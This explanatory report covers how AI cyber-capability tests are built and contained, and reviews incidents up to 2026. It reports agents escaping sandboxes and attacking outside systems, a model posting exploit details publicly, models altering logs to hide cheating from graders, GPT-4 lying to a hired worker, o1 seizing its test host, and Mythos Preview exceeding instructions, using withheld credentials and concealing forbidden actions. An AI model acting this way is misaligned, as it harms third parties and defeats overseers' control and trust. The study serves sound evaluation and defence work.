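# Security of the test environment in dangerous capability evaluations of AI

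## How a dangerous capability test works and what it can touch

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as break into computer systems or help someone produce a pathogen. Companies that develop the most advanced models run these tests before release, as do outside bodies such as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the independent evaluator METR and the security company Irregular. In cyberattack tests, the model works as an agent, which means that software connects it to tools so it can run commands on a computer, read the results and choose its next step. The computers and networks around the agent are real even when the scenario is fictional, and both the agent and outsiders can attack them. In 2026, agents in tests run by or for OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted on real systems belonging to people who had no part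 in the tests.

### Why testers look for an upper bound

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The ability to write working attack code meets that definition if a shortage of people who could write it was holding attackers back. Musheno distinguishes dangerous capability from alignment, which is whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. A model can help a criminal by obeying perfectly, and it may be too weak to hurt anybody even if it disobeys. Developers have large harms in mind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for matching safeguards to model abilities, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions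 of dollars in economic losses.

To decide how much protection a model needs before release, a developer wants to know the most that a determined person could get out of it. No test measures this directly. If a model breaks into a practice machine, the testers learn that it can do at least that much. A failure is less informative, because the cause may be a lack of skill, a clumsy prompt, a missing tool or too little time. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. The blog ailabwatch agreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that tests give a lower bound, but objected that "the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities".

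Testers bridge that gap by working to draw out the model's abilities, which the field calls elicitation. If they have worked at least as hard as a likely attacker would, with tools at least as good, and the model still fails, the attacker will probably fail too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use elicitation that minimizes underestimates of a model's abilities and matches what potential misusers could manage. Signatories might give the model more computing time, better agent software or further training.

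The chance of seeing a capability also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes pass@k, the likelihood that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. A ten per cent success rate would be a failure for a customer-service agent, but not for an attacker who needs to succeed only once and can try ten times unnoticed.

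Safeguards interfere with these tests. If the model declines to attack the practice machine, the testers do not know whether it could have. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) worry about such false negatives, where the test misses a dangerous ability. They suggest that evaluators can get closer to the upper bound of a model's ability by querying versions that do not refuse and switching off the filters around the model.

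OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) gives an example of how a developer uses the result of such a test. It reports that after internal tests of Astra, then unreleased, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, a level defined in its framework. OpenAI did not need to show that Astra had these capabilities, because it was enough that the tests no longer supported the claim that Astra lacked them.

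### One run, from prompt to score

Capture the flag is a common cyber test and an exercise that human security experts also train on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a version in which the testers give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag, and the testers don't tell it how.

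Everything around the model in such a test is the evaluation harness: the agent software, the tools, the machines and network, the targets, the scorer and the logs. (Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for the infrastructure that runs and grades tests, and gives the software that turns a model into an agent its own name, the agent harness.)

A run begins with a prompt that describes the scenario and the goal. Careful testers also use it to state the scope, meaning the systems and actions that the test permits. OpenAI (2026) uses the term "authorization boundary" in a notice about tests by outside partners. Because a prompt can only describe that boundary, whether the agent can cross it depends on how the machines are set up.

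The agent software passes the prompt to the model. The model replies with text that can include a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or open a file. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which this request goes to Inspect, the institute's open-source testing framework. Inspect runs outside the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything beyond it. Inspect sends the command into the sandbox and collects the result, and the loop repeats. METR's *Isolation Levels* describes the same layout, with a "runner" that calls the model from outside the sandboxes. In both designs, the agent's commands run and take effect inside the sandbox, while the model runs elsewhere. An "escape" in this setting therefore usually means that the commands reached a machine they should not have reached, not necessarily that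 the model copied itself.

The commands run inside the sandbox in a container or a virtual machine. An ordinary container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host machine. METR notes that code that takes over a kernel controls everything running on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker must get through one more layer. AISI's toolkit supports both, with virtual machines intended for high-risk tests.

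The agent needs tools for hacking and will try to install some, so the harness needs a package source. In the technical report on its July 2026 incident, OpenAI explains that its containers fetched software from internal mirrors and did not contact public registries directly. This limited direct outside access and made the work more reliable. But a mirror is also a weak point, because every container can reach it and it has to reach the outside to fetch new packages. It may therefore have egress, a route for traffic to leave the environment, that the containers lack. OpenAI's agents got out mainly through flaws in the mirror.

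A model can also bypass the sandbox through web search or code execution tools that some providers run on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR advises testers to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

The next part of the test is the target, one or more machines with weaknesses for the agent to find. According to AISI's documentation, Inspect can create these too, because its sandboxes can supply network hosts for a cyber test. A target that simulates a whole network is called a cyber range. Designers make ranges realistic because they want to know what a model could do to real systems. Anthropic points out that a realistic-looking target is therefore no clear sign to the model that it has left the simulation. So testers cannot count on the agent to notice by itself where the exercise ends.

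The scorer can be simple code that compares the agent's submission with the string the testers planted, which is fast, cheap and objective. But the comparison gives the same mark whether the agent got the string by breaking in or found it somewhere else. In ExploitGym, a test of whether models can develop working exploits, OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could find and exploit the flaw itself, without getting the answer another way. A hole in the containment therefore undermines the measurement as well as the security, because an agent that can reach somebody's stored solutions may score well without having the skill.

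The last part of the test setup is logging. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines an AI sandbox as a "bounded, instrumented assurance environment", which includes recording as well as confinement. Anthropic distinguishes a trial's transcript, which records outputs, tool calls and reasoning, from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can report in the transcript that it has booked a flight when no reservation exists in the database. For security, testers also need records of network traffic, and a person or program must check the records soon enough to prevent harm, because a later review can only explain it. Anthropic found its own incidents, the earliest from April 2026, by reviewing transcripts in July.

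All these parts make up the attack surface of the test, the points at which someone or something can attack or misuse it. In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the research and the first incident reports, Siddik (2026) complains that capability studies usually treat tools, privileges and network controls as background detail. Siddik concludes from the incidents that the test environment is itself part of the security boundary. A benchmark score does not show whether that boundary held.

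### Which way an attack can go

The danger that drew public attention in 2026 was the one tests pose to third parties. An agent that can reach the internet can attack systems whose owners have not agreed to the test and do not know about it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusion.

Attacks can also target the tester. AISI blocked all outside network access except internal relays to language models, then asked an agent built on the program OpenClaw to find out what it could about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of the cloud setup and reconstructed a timeline of research activity. An intruder would want this kind of information first. The agent was following instructions, so the experiment is evidence of how much an agent can learn from inside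 a sealed sandbox, not of any inclination to pry.

An agent can also target the scoring inside the test environment. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message records to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the observed attempts changed the logs that ultimately reach OpenAI's graders and monitors, and OpenAI found little sign of efforts to mislead human reviewers. The attempts still matter to anyone who relies on a score, because they show that a scorer within the agent's reach also needs securing.

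People outside the test may also try to get at the model or the results. Charnock and colleagues list leaks of security-critical findings, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and deliberate misuse by a dishonest evaluator, who could have an unrestricted model help with a real cyberattack. An outsider can also hijack the agent and use it as a tool. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* distinguishes this kind of agent, an attack vector, from one that is itself the threat actor. Hijackers often use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that the agent will read. In the studies that Siddik collects, prompt injection and attacks that poison an agent's memory succeeded in about 24 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the agent, the route and whether defences were on. These results show that the method works, but they vary too much to predict how often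 it would succeed against a cyber test.

Researchers studied hijacking and leaks well before they paid much attention to agents attacking outward. Siddik found that the closest earlier surveys mostly catalogue attacks *against* agents. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues named two main challenges in giving evaluators deeper access: security risks (leaks and misuse by people) and the strain on a company's staff. They do not include the risk that a test breaks into a stranger's server. These threats can also combine, as they did at OpenAI, where the agents compromised one of the company's internal services on their way to the internet.

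### Which protections a tester can take away

A model in ordinary commercial use has several protections. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. A version without that training is called a helpful-only model. Cyber classifiers are separate filters that read the model's inputs or outputs and block what looks dangerous. Production instructions are standing text that a developer puts before every task. Those in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, encourage the model to stay within bounds. In live monitoring, a person or program checks the agent's actions as they happen. For example, OpenAI's "auto-review" has a second model examine any action that needs elevated permissions and either block it or ask the user.

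Removing one of these safeguards leaves the others in place. A model without classifiers may still refuse, and classifiers will still block many requests to a helpful-only model. "Safeguards off" is therefore a vague description of a test, and the incidents of 2026 involved different combinations of safeguards. Anthropic's models ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring but kept their safety training. OpenAI's ran without the deployed cyber safeguards, the production system prompt or auto-review. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and had general security monitoring, but none designed to watch the test as it ran.

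It is hard to say how much each layer contributes. In preliminary experiments after its incident, OpenAI put back the Codex instructions and agent software, and the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than one per cent of its previous level. That is a large effect for something that is neither a filter nor a change to the model. But OpenAI restored both together, so the result does not show which of them caused the drop.

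Outside testers can work with an unguarded model without deep access. Charnock and colleagues classify both helpful-only versions and switchable classifiers as "black-box" access, the shallowest kind, in which an evaluator sends queries and reads answers but has no access to the weights.

Unlike the other protections, containment does not depend on how the model behaves. But as METR writes, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." METR therefore recommends that in the riskiest tests a person review the agent's actions live, with the power to stop the run. The more of the other protections a tester removes, the more safety depends on containment. Anthropic likewise writes that testing without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

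### Escape, misconfiguration and out-of-scope action

AISI's guidance classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the agent has, how well the sandbox protects its host machine, and what the agent can reach over the network. Containment can fail on any of them.

In an escape, the agent breaks through a barrier. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they used previously unknown software flaws to get out of an isolated environment. In a misconfiguration, the barrier was never there, although the testers believed it was. Anthropic's agents, working in an environment from Irregular, had an open path to the internet although, according to their prompt, they had none. In an out-of-scope act, the agent uses access that the testers granted on purpose for something they did not authorise. AISI's agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and some of them used it to approach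 real people and organisations.

Accounts of the incidents do not always distinguish between escapes, misconfigurations and out-of-scope acts. CSIS's primer mentions that, after OpenAI's disclosure, other frontier models were found "escaping controlled cyber evaluations". "Escaping" does not fit the cases that Anthropic and AISI disclosed, since Anthropic describes an open path and AISI states that no model escaped its sandbox. The distinction matters because an escape is evidence of the model's skill at breaking barriers, while a misconfiguration is no evidence of that skill but strong evidence about whether anybody tested the network before the run. A misconfiguration also makes the agent's judgement harder to assess, because the agent was acting on false information from its testers. An out-of-scope act raises questions about the agent's judgement and about how clearly the testers had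 defined the scope.

The line between sanctioned and unsanctioned actions can be blurry. The prompt in AISI's test named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but, according to OpenAI, it did not explain which uses of the open internet were allowed. AISI judged certain actions unsanctioned because they involved real outside accounts and services and because the task did not require them. This standard is reasonable, but the agents had not been given it. A single incident can also involve both a barrier that the agent broke and another that was never put up.

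To estimate the upper bound of capability well, testers use a strong model, remove whatever limits its performance, give it good tools and plenty of time, and set it against realistic targets, sometimes with open internet access. These choices also make a containment failure more likely or more harmful. The problem is clearest in cyber tests, because the skill being measured includes getting past barriers, and testers must build their own barriers before they know how good the model is at this. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier generations of models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

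## How cyber tests are designed: ExploitGym and simulated networks

Cyber tests differ in how much of an attack they cover. ExploitGym, a public benchmark from May 2026, tests the hard step of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. AISI's cyber ranges test many steps, with the agent moving through a simulated company network. OpenAI's agents were running ExploitGym when they broke out in July 2026, and AISI's agents were working on ranges when they approached real people.

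### ExploitGym: from a known flaw to a working attack

An attacker can do little with a flaw that crashes a program until they turn it into an exploit, here meaning an attack that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent an input that triggers such a flaw and tests whether the agent can develop the exploit. Its 898 tasks use real flaws that the software's maintainers have since patched. Of these tasks, 520 come from ordinary open-source programs, 185 from V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers) and 193 from the Linux kernel.

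For each task, the agent gets the vulnerable source code with build instructions, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and the compiled program with its settings. By default, the researchers withhold the patch, which would reveal the root cause. The target program runs in a separate container or, for kernel tasks, in a virtual machine. The agent can experiment on its own copy, but only the target holds the flag. The agent reaches the target through a narrow entry point, as a user without special rights, and can ask a controller to reset it to a clean state.

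The environment generates the flag dynamically, so a model cannot have memorised it. To succeed, the agent must capture the flag by exploiting the flaw that the task specified. A second AI agent, the judge, reads the full record of the attempt and fails it if the agent used an easier flaw or copied a known public exploit. Two of the researchers checked the judges against 58 attempts that they had labelled by hand. A judge built on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58. One built on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and accepted an exploit of the wrong flaw in the other two. Only the Claude judge graded the runs of Claude Mythos Preview, so that model's total may be slightly too high.

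At launch, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the target's standard defences off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (17 per cent) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13 per cent). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. When the researchers reran the solved tasks with those defences on, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21. The conditions were not quite equal. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file, although Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of the results, that all models had identical prompts.

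Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, but 69 and 90 of these, respectively, did not count because the agent had used a different flaw from the one in the task. Usually it had come across a more powerful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. More rarely, it concluded that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for another. Wang and colleagues regard this as an important sign of capability. It also matters for security, because a capable agent whose assigned route is blocked may look for another. These detours still led to the assigned target, but the judge cannot prevent them because it only disqualifies them after the run.

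The launch scores were lower bounds on what the models could do. With a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview kept finding exploits well after two hours, while Opus 4.6 stopped gaining after about half an hour. Some failures were refusals, because the models kept their safety training even though the developers had switched off their filters. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds. With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. Across all models and the longer runs, the launch experiments solved at most 239 tasks, leaving at least 659 unsolved.

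Scores have risen a great deal since. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 42.4 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in the autumn. The size of the improvement over Mythos Preview's 17 per cent depends on whether OpenAI kept the two-hour limit and the single attempt.

### AISI's ranges: a whole network

AISI began by adapting public capture-the-flag challenges. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the institute then began building its own ranges because those challenges were too simple, not realistic enough and poor at representing defensive monitoring. Short tasks have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish strong models well. Epoch AI, a research group, found that scores had nearly reached the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview.

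The best-known range is The Last Ones. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The agent starts with access to the network but no login credentials. The Decoder writes that the agent has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and move from one machine to the next. The institute divides the attack into 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

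AISI counts the steps an agent completes and plots the total against the number of tokens (units of text) the model processes, up to 100 million per run. A failed run therefore still yields a measurement, whereas an ExploitGym attempt either succeeds or fails. The plot also indicates whether a larger token budget would have helped, but not why an agent got stuck. AISI points out that the agent may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be unable to sustain a long plan.

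In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, according to the Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. With only ten attempts each, a difference between three and six could easily be chance. Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, which centres on the systems that control industrial equipment, are better evidence that the newer version was stronger. It finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished that range before.

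Both ranges were easy in important ways. Their builders had planted weaknesses for the agent to find, there were no defenders, and the agent was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after gaining access to them.

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The AI Security Institute published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model with published range results, solved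 the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed. If its true success rate were 78 per cent, it would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in 20, since 0.78^12 ≈ 0.05. When two models succeed in every run on a range, evaluators can no longer rank them by success rate, only by time and cost. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

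The result has limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the range had automated controls but no security team to notice the intruder and respond. A setup error also gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no credentials, but they started much like an attacker who already had a foothold, so the runs provide little evidence about their ability to break in from outside. Internet access was off throughout, so the error extended their access only within the range. However, experts had reviewed the range, and the error occurred a few months after AISI's own incident. Testers could make the same kind of mistake at the outer boundary.

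### Realistic companies and real software

Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. On a real network, an intruder learns from documents and staff lists which machines matter and who can log in to them. A range without such material would not test this part of an intruder's skill. A convincing setting also makes the model less likely to recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

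An invented company may share its name or web address with a real one. This is harmless in a sealed range, but on an open network the agent may find the real company and have good reason, given its instructions, to think it is the target. Realism also makes the investigation afterwards harder. In August, AISI could not say with certainty how far its agents had believed they were in a fictional scenario.

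ExploitGym and similar benchmarks take their flaws from real projects, because a test on invented programs cannot show that a model can break the programs people use. Using real software creates another risk, which is that the model may find zero-days, flaws that the maintainers do not yet know about. In a test on recent V8 flaws described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found two zero-days and used them in its attack. OpenAI began reporting them to the maintainers. Until the maintainers fix such a flaw, the test's logs contain an attack that would work on other people's computers, so the tester has to guard them.

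### Targets out of reach and tasks without a solution

Range designers deliberately put some machines out of the agent's reach, because finding a way to them is part of the test. A target can also be unreachable because something has broken, and the agent may be unable to tell the difference, since its connection fails in both cases. The test rewards trying other routes, but when the target is broken, those routes lead only to systems that nobody meant the agent to attack. The fault also makes the score misleading, because the agent's failure looks like a lack of skill. ExploitGym's reset function handles the common case in which the agent has crashed the target itself. For other faults, the harness would have to check that the target still responds and stop the run if it does not.

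Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every ExploitGym task, and they acknowledge that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. They accept this because exploits are extremely hard to write, and because a model cannot memorise answers that do not exist. It also leaves room for stronger models to improve. But nobody knows the maximum score, so 42.4 per cent may be closer to it than it looks.

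An agent also gets no credit for correctly giving up on an unsolvable task. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Opus 4.6, and its records show that it often gave up early after judging a flaw unexploitable. That judgment may have been right on some tasks, but those attempts still counted as failures. In one variant of ExploitBench, a separate benchmark of 41 V8 flaws, the harness encourages a model to continue if it stops before using up its budget, according to Cheng and colleagues. This is a sound way to elicit a model's capabilities, but it also pushes an agent to continue after it has run out of permitted approaches.

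There is some evidence that this pressure leads to misconduct. In a number of AISI's July runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, but that this cannot be the whole explanation, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI later turned the hardest or impossible ExploitGym tasks into a test for cheating, with decoy targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to get at the decoys in 56 per cent of runs. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately, so a hard task does not make misconduct inevitable. Without the same test on easy tasks, it is unclear how much the difficulty contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol's result.

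AISI responded to its incident by adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. These checks suit a range like The Last Ones, where the designers know the route because they built it. They are harder to apply to ExploitGym, because dropping every task that no person or model has solved would remove the hardest part of the benchmark. Zero Energy has no intended route to check. In tests like ExploitGym and Zero Energy, the designers may not know whether a solution exists until an agent finds one, so they have to contain the agent on the assumption that it may not find any.

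### Public answers

A public benchmark lets other researchers repeat the test and compare models, but its answers may be public too. A model may have seen them in training, which researchers call contamination, or may look them up during the run. Fresh tasks reduce contamination, and a closed network keeps the model from searching the web.

Some of ExploitGym's kernel tasks come from kernelCTF, a public programme whose submissions include full exploits and write-ups. An agent that reproduced one of these would capture a real flag, so the benchmark relies on the judge to recognise the copy. OpenAI suspected contamination from training data when Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so it built a version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. According to noze, Astra scored 39 per cent on the newer set. Memorisation would explain much of that drop,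 but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

An answer key is a security problem mainly because it gives the agent a reason to leave the test environment. Keeping the answers private leaves that incentive in place, but the agent would have to search the tester's own storage, or that of a company hosting the files, instead of public websites.

### Tools and internet access

ExploitGym supplies no specialised tools for analysing flaws, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding some might raise the scores. Testers can install tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need, and a bad guess makes the model look weaker than it is. Letting the agent download its own tools avoids this problem. It also gives the agent what a real attacker would have, which is why AISI's July test included internet access, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more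 secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). But unless testers restrict the connection, the agent can also use it to attack other people's systems or send messages to strangers.

A live connection can also distort the measurement. Websites change between runs, and agents leave things behind on them. In AISI's test, later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on the public internet. Their attempts were therefore not independent, although the pass@k formula assumes they are.

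Testers can instead simulate the internet by putting copies of software stores and websites inside the range. The agent can then look things up without touching anyone else's systems, and every run starts from the same state. But someone has to build those copies, and they may leave out a page the agent needs. A good imitation also makes it harder for the agent to notice a leak to the real internet.

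Zero Energy is evidence that a closed test can still measure a very capable model. Without internet access, both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, building or repairing their own tools. GPT-5.6 Sol failed under the same conditions. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Nobody has published a run of the range with downloads allowed, so it is not known how much internet access would have helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

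## Containment problems before the summer of 2026

Tests had reached the testers' own infrastructure and people not involved in the testing well before the incidents of summer 2026. In the best-known early case, in 2023, an agent running on GPT-4 hired a real person and falsely denied being a robot.

### GPT-4 and o1

OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources on its own. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's report on the model's risks, ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. In one task, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd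 jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one, and replied that it had a vision impairment.

The test involved much more human help than this summary suggests. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* explains that the team had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked for the agent and described the resulting pages to it in text. The prompt included a false name, a payment card and an instruction to hire someone. When the agent got stuck, the researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint to ask the worker again. The model came up with the lie itself, but the CAPTCHA timed out before the agent could submit the worker's answer. The researcher did not want to press the worker further and ended the test.

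OpenAI's account ends with the worker supplying the answer, which makes the attempt look more successful than it was. Overall, ARC found that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself. ARC had tested only early versions, without extra training for the task, and OpenAI acknowledged that the released model was better in some relevant ways.

No barrier failed in this test, because the testers themselves put the agent in contact with an outsider, who evidently did not know about the experiment. But a researcher carried out every browsing action and could refuse a bad one before it took effect. ARC later stopped helping agents that got stuck, and people altered an agent's behaviour only to get around refusals, which made the results easier to interpret. Automating the browser, however, removes the researcher's chance to intervene unless the testers add a separate check.

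In 2024, another OpenAI model, o1, gained access to the infrastructure of its own test. ZME Science describes a capture-the-flag task with a broken target. While looking for the fault, o1 found a misconfiguration that gave it control over the containers on the machine hosting the test. After failing to diagnose the target, it used that control to obtain the flag without solving the task as intended.

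The model had a reason to look elsewhere because the target was broken, and a misconfigured host, also an ordinary fault, let it do so. According to this account, the agent stayed on the testers' own equipment, so the main damage was to the measurement. The same two faults would be more serious on a host that could reach the internet.

### Mythos Preview leaves its sandbox

In April 2026, Anthropic described a more serious case in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. During a behavioural test, a simulated user gave an early version of the model a secured sandbox computer and told it to try to escape and message the researcher running the test. The computer was meant to reach only a few predetermined services. The model developed an exploit that gave it broad internet access, then notified the researcher as instructed. Without being asked, it also posted details of the exploit on several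 obscure but public websites, apparently to demonstrate its success.

The researcher found out about the escape from an unexpected email while in a park. The sandbox computer was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights, and the model showed no ability to reach those weights or any other internal system. Anthropic therefore does not regard the case as a full escape from containment.

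Press coverage sometimes left out the most important part of the set-up, which was that the model had instructions to escape. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) omitted this, and its headline presented the escape as the reason Anthropic would not release the model. In the system card, Anthropic attributes the restricted release to the model's improved cyber capabilities in general.

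The model had been told to get out, so doing so showed skill rather than poor judgement. The evidence of poor judgement is the public posts, which were also a security problem because anyone who found them might have learned how to defeat a similar restriction.

External testers also examined an early version of Mythos Preview and found it highly capable of escaping sandboxes through known flaws or misconfigurations. In a harder test, with a properly configured sandbox and up-to-date patches, it found no new exploit. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's result if the model left Anthropic's sandbox through a known flaw or a configuration error, which is possible given the company's account.

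### What a 24-hour check missed

The sandbox test was one of several serious incidents with early versions of the model. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation, and it shut down all similar evaluations running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In others, it obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. In fewer than 0.001 per cent of interactions, it took an action that it appeared to recognise as forbidden and tried to hide it.

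Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing a hidden goal of its own. That is reassuring about the model's aims but less reassuring for testers, because an agent in a cyber test also has a hard task and is strongly pushed to complete it.

To catch such problems early, the company introduced a 24-hour testing window before letting staff use Mythos Preview as an agent. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, such as replaying a week of real coding requests from staff. Security specialists also tried to get the model to steal its own weights, but it refused. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The worst behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

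Rare behaviour takes many tests to find. Suppose a model attempts a cover-up once in 100,000 interactions, the upper limit of Anthropic's estimate. By the pass@k formula, the chance of seeing at least one cover-up in 1,000 interactions is about one per cent, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 300,000 interactions.

Even a very large number of tests would not have been enough if they did not resemble the sessions in which the incidents happened. Anthropic's automated audits struggled to imitate those sessions, which were long and took place on computers connected to a network. A rate measured in short conversations may be much too low for such sessions, and a long cyber test is more like them than like a conversation. The company also found a tension between restricting access during the check and exposing the model to the variety of work it would do afterwards.

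Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response and added evaluations aimed at these behaviours. It also plans to rehearse the 24-hour check on earlier versions of future models and to run more of its tests inside the agent software that its staff use. It reported no similarly severe misbehaviour from the final version, but the model still took reckless shortcuts when the stakes were lower. Anthropic asked outside users not to deploy it where such actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

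### What leaks from inside a sandbox

An agent can cause a security problem without leaving its sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, which was public by April 2026, traces the leaks in the OpenClaw experiment mostly to ordinary details that people had left in place. Network settings still contained references to AISI, and a username revealed an employee's full name. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models (models given additional training), and the agent used these names to reconstruct the history of AISI's research.

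AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. When AISI added a layer to hide its internal addresses, the agent bypassed the layer and still identified AISI. Removing known clues one by one was therefore a poor defence, at least against an agent that had been asked to look for them.

Such information matters more once an agent can communicate with outside systems. Many of AISI's tests need external services that the institute does not control, such as websites and code repositories. An agent could include sensitive details in its requests to these services, either through its own reasoning or because of a prompt injection.

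Results can also be unreliable if an agent knows it is being tested, because it may behave better than it would elsewhere or deliberately underperform to look less capable. OpenClaw concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation. Removing more details from the environment may not prevent this, since AISI points out that an unusually empty environment can itself be a sign of a test. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs, in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. Neither the OpenClaw nor the Mythos Preview finding shows how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

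### Outsiders reach Mythos Preview

People can also gain access to a restricted model without attacking a sandbox. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group on a private Discord channel started using Mythos Preview without permission on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that one member of the group worked for a contractor of Anthropic's. The group had also used leaked information about the company's past practices.

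According to Fortune, the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report about two weeks later. Anthropic told reporters that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" (also quoted in eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). The company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

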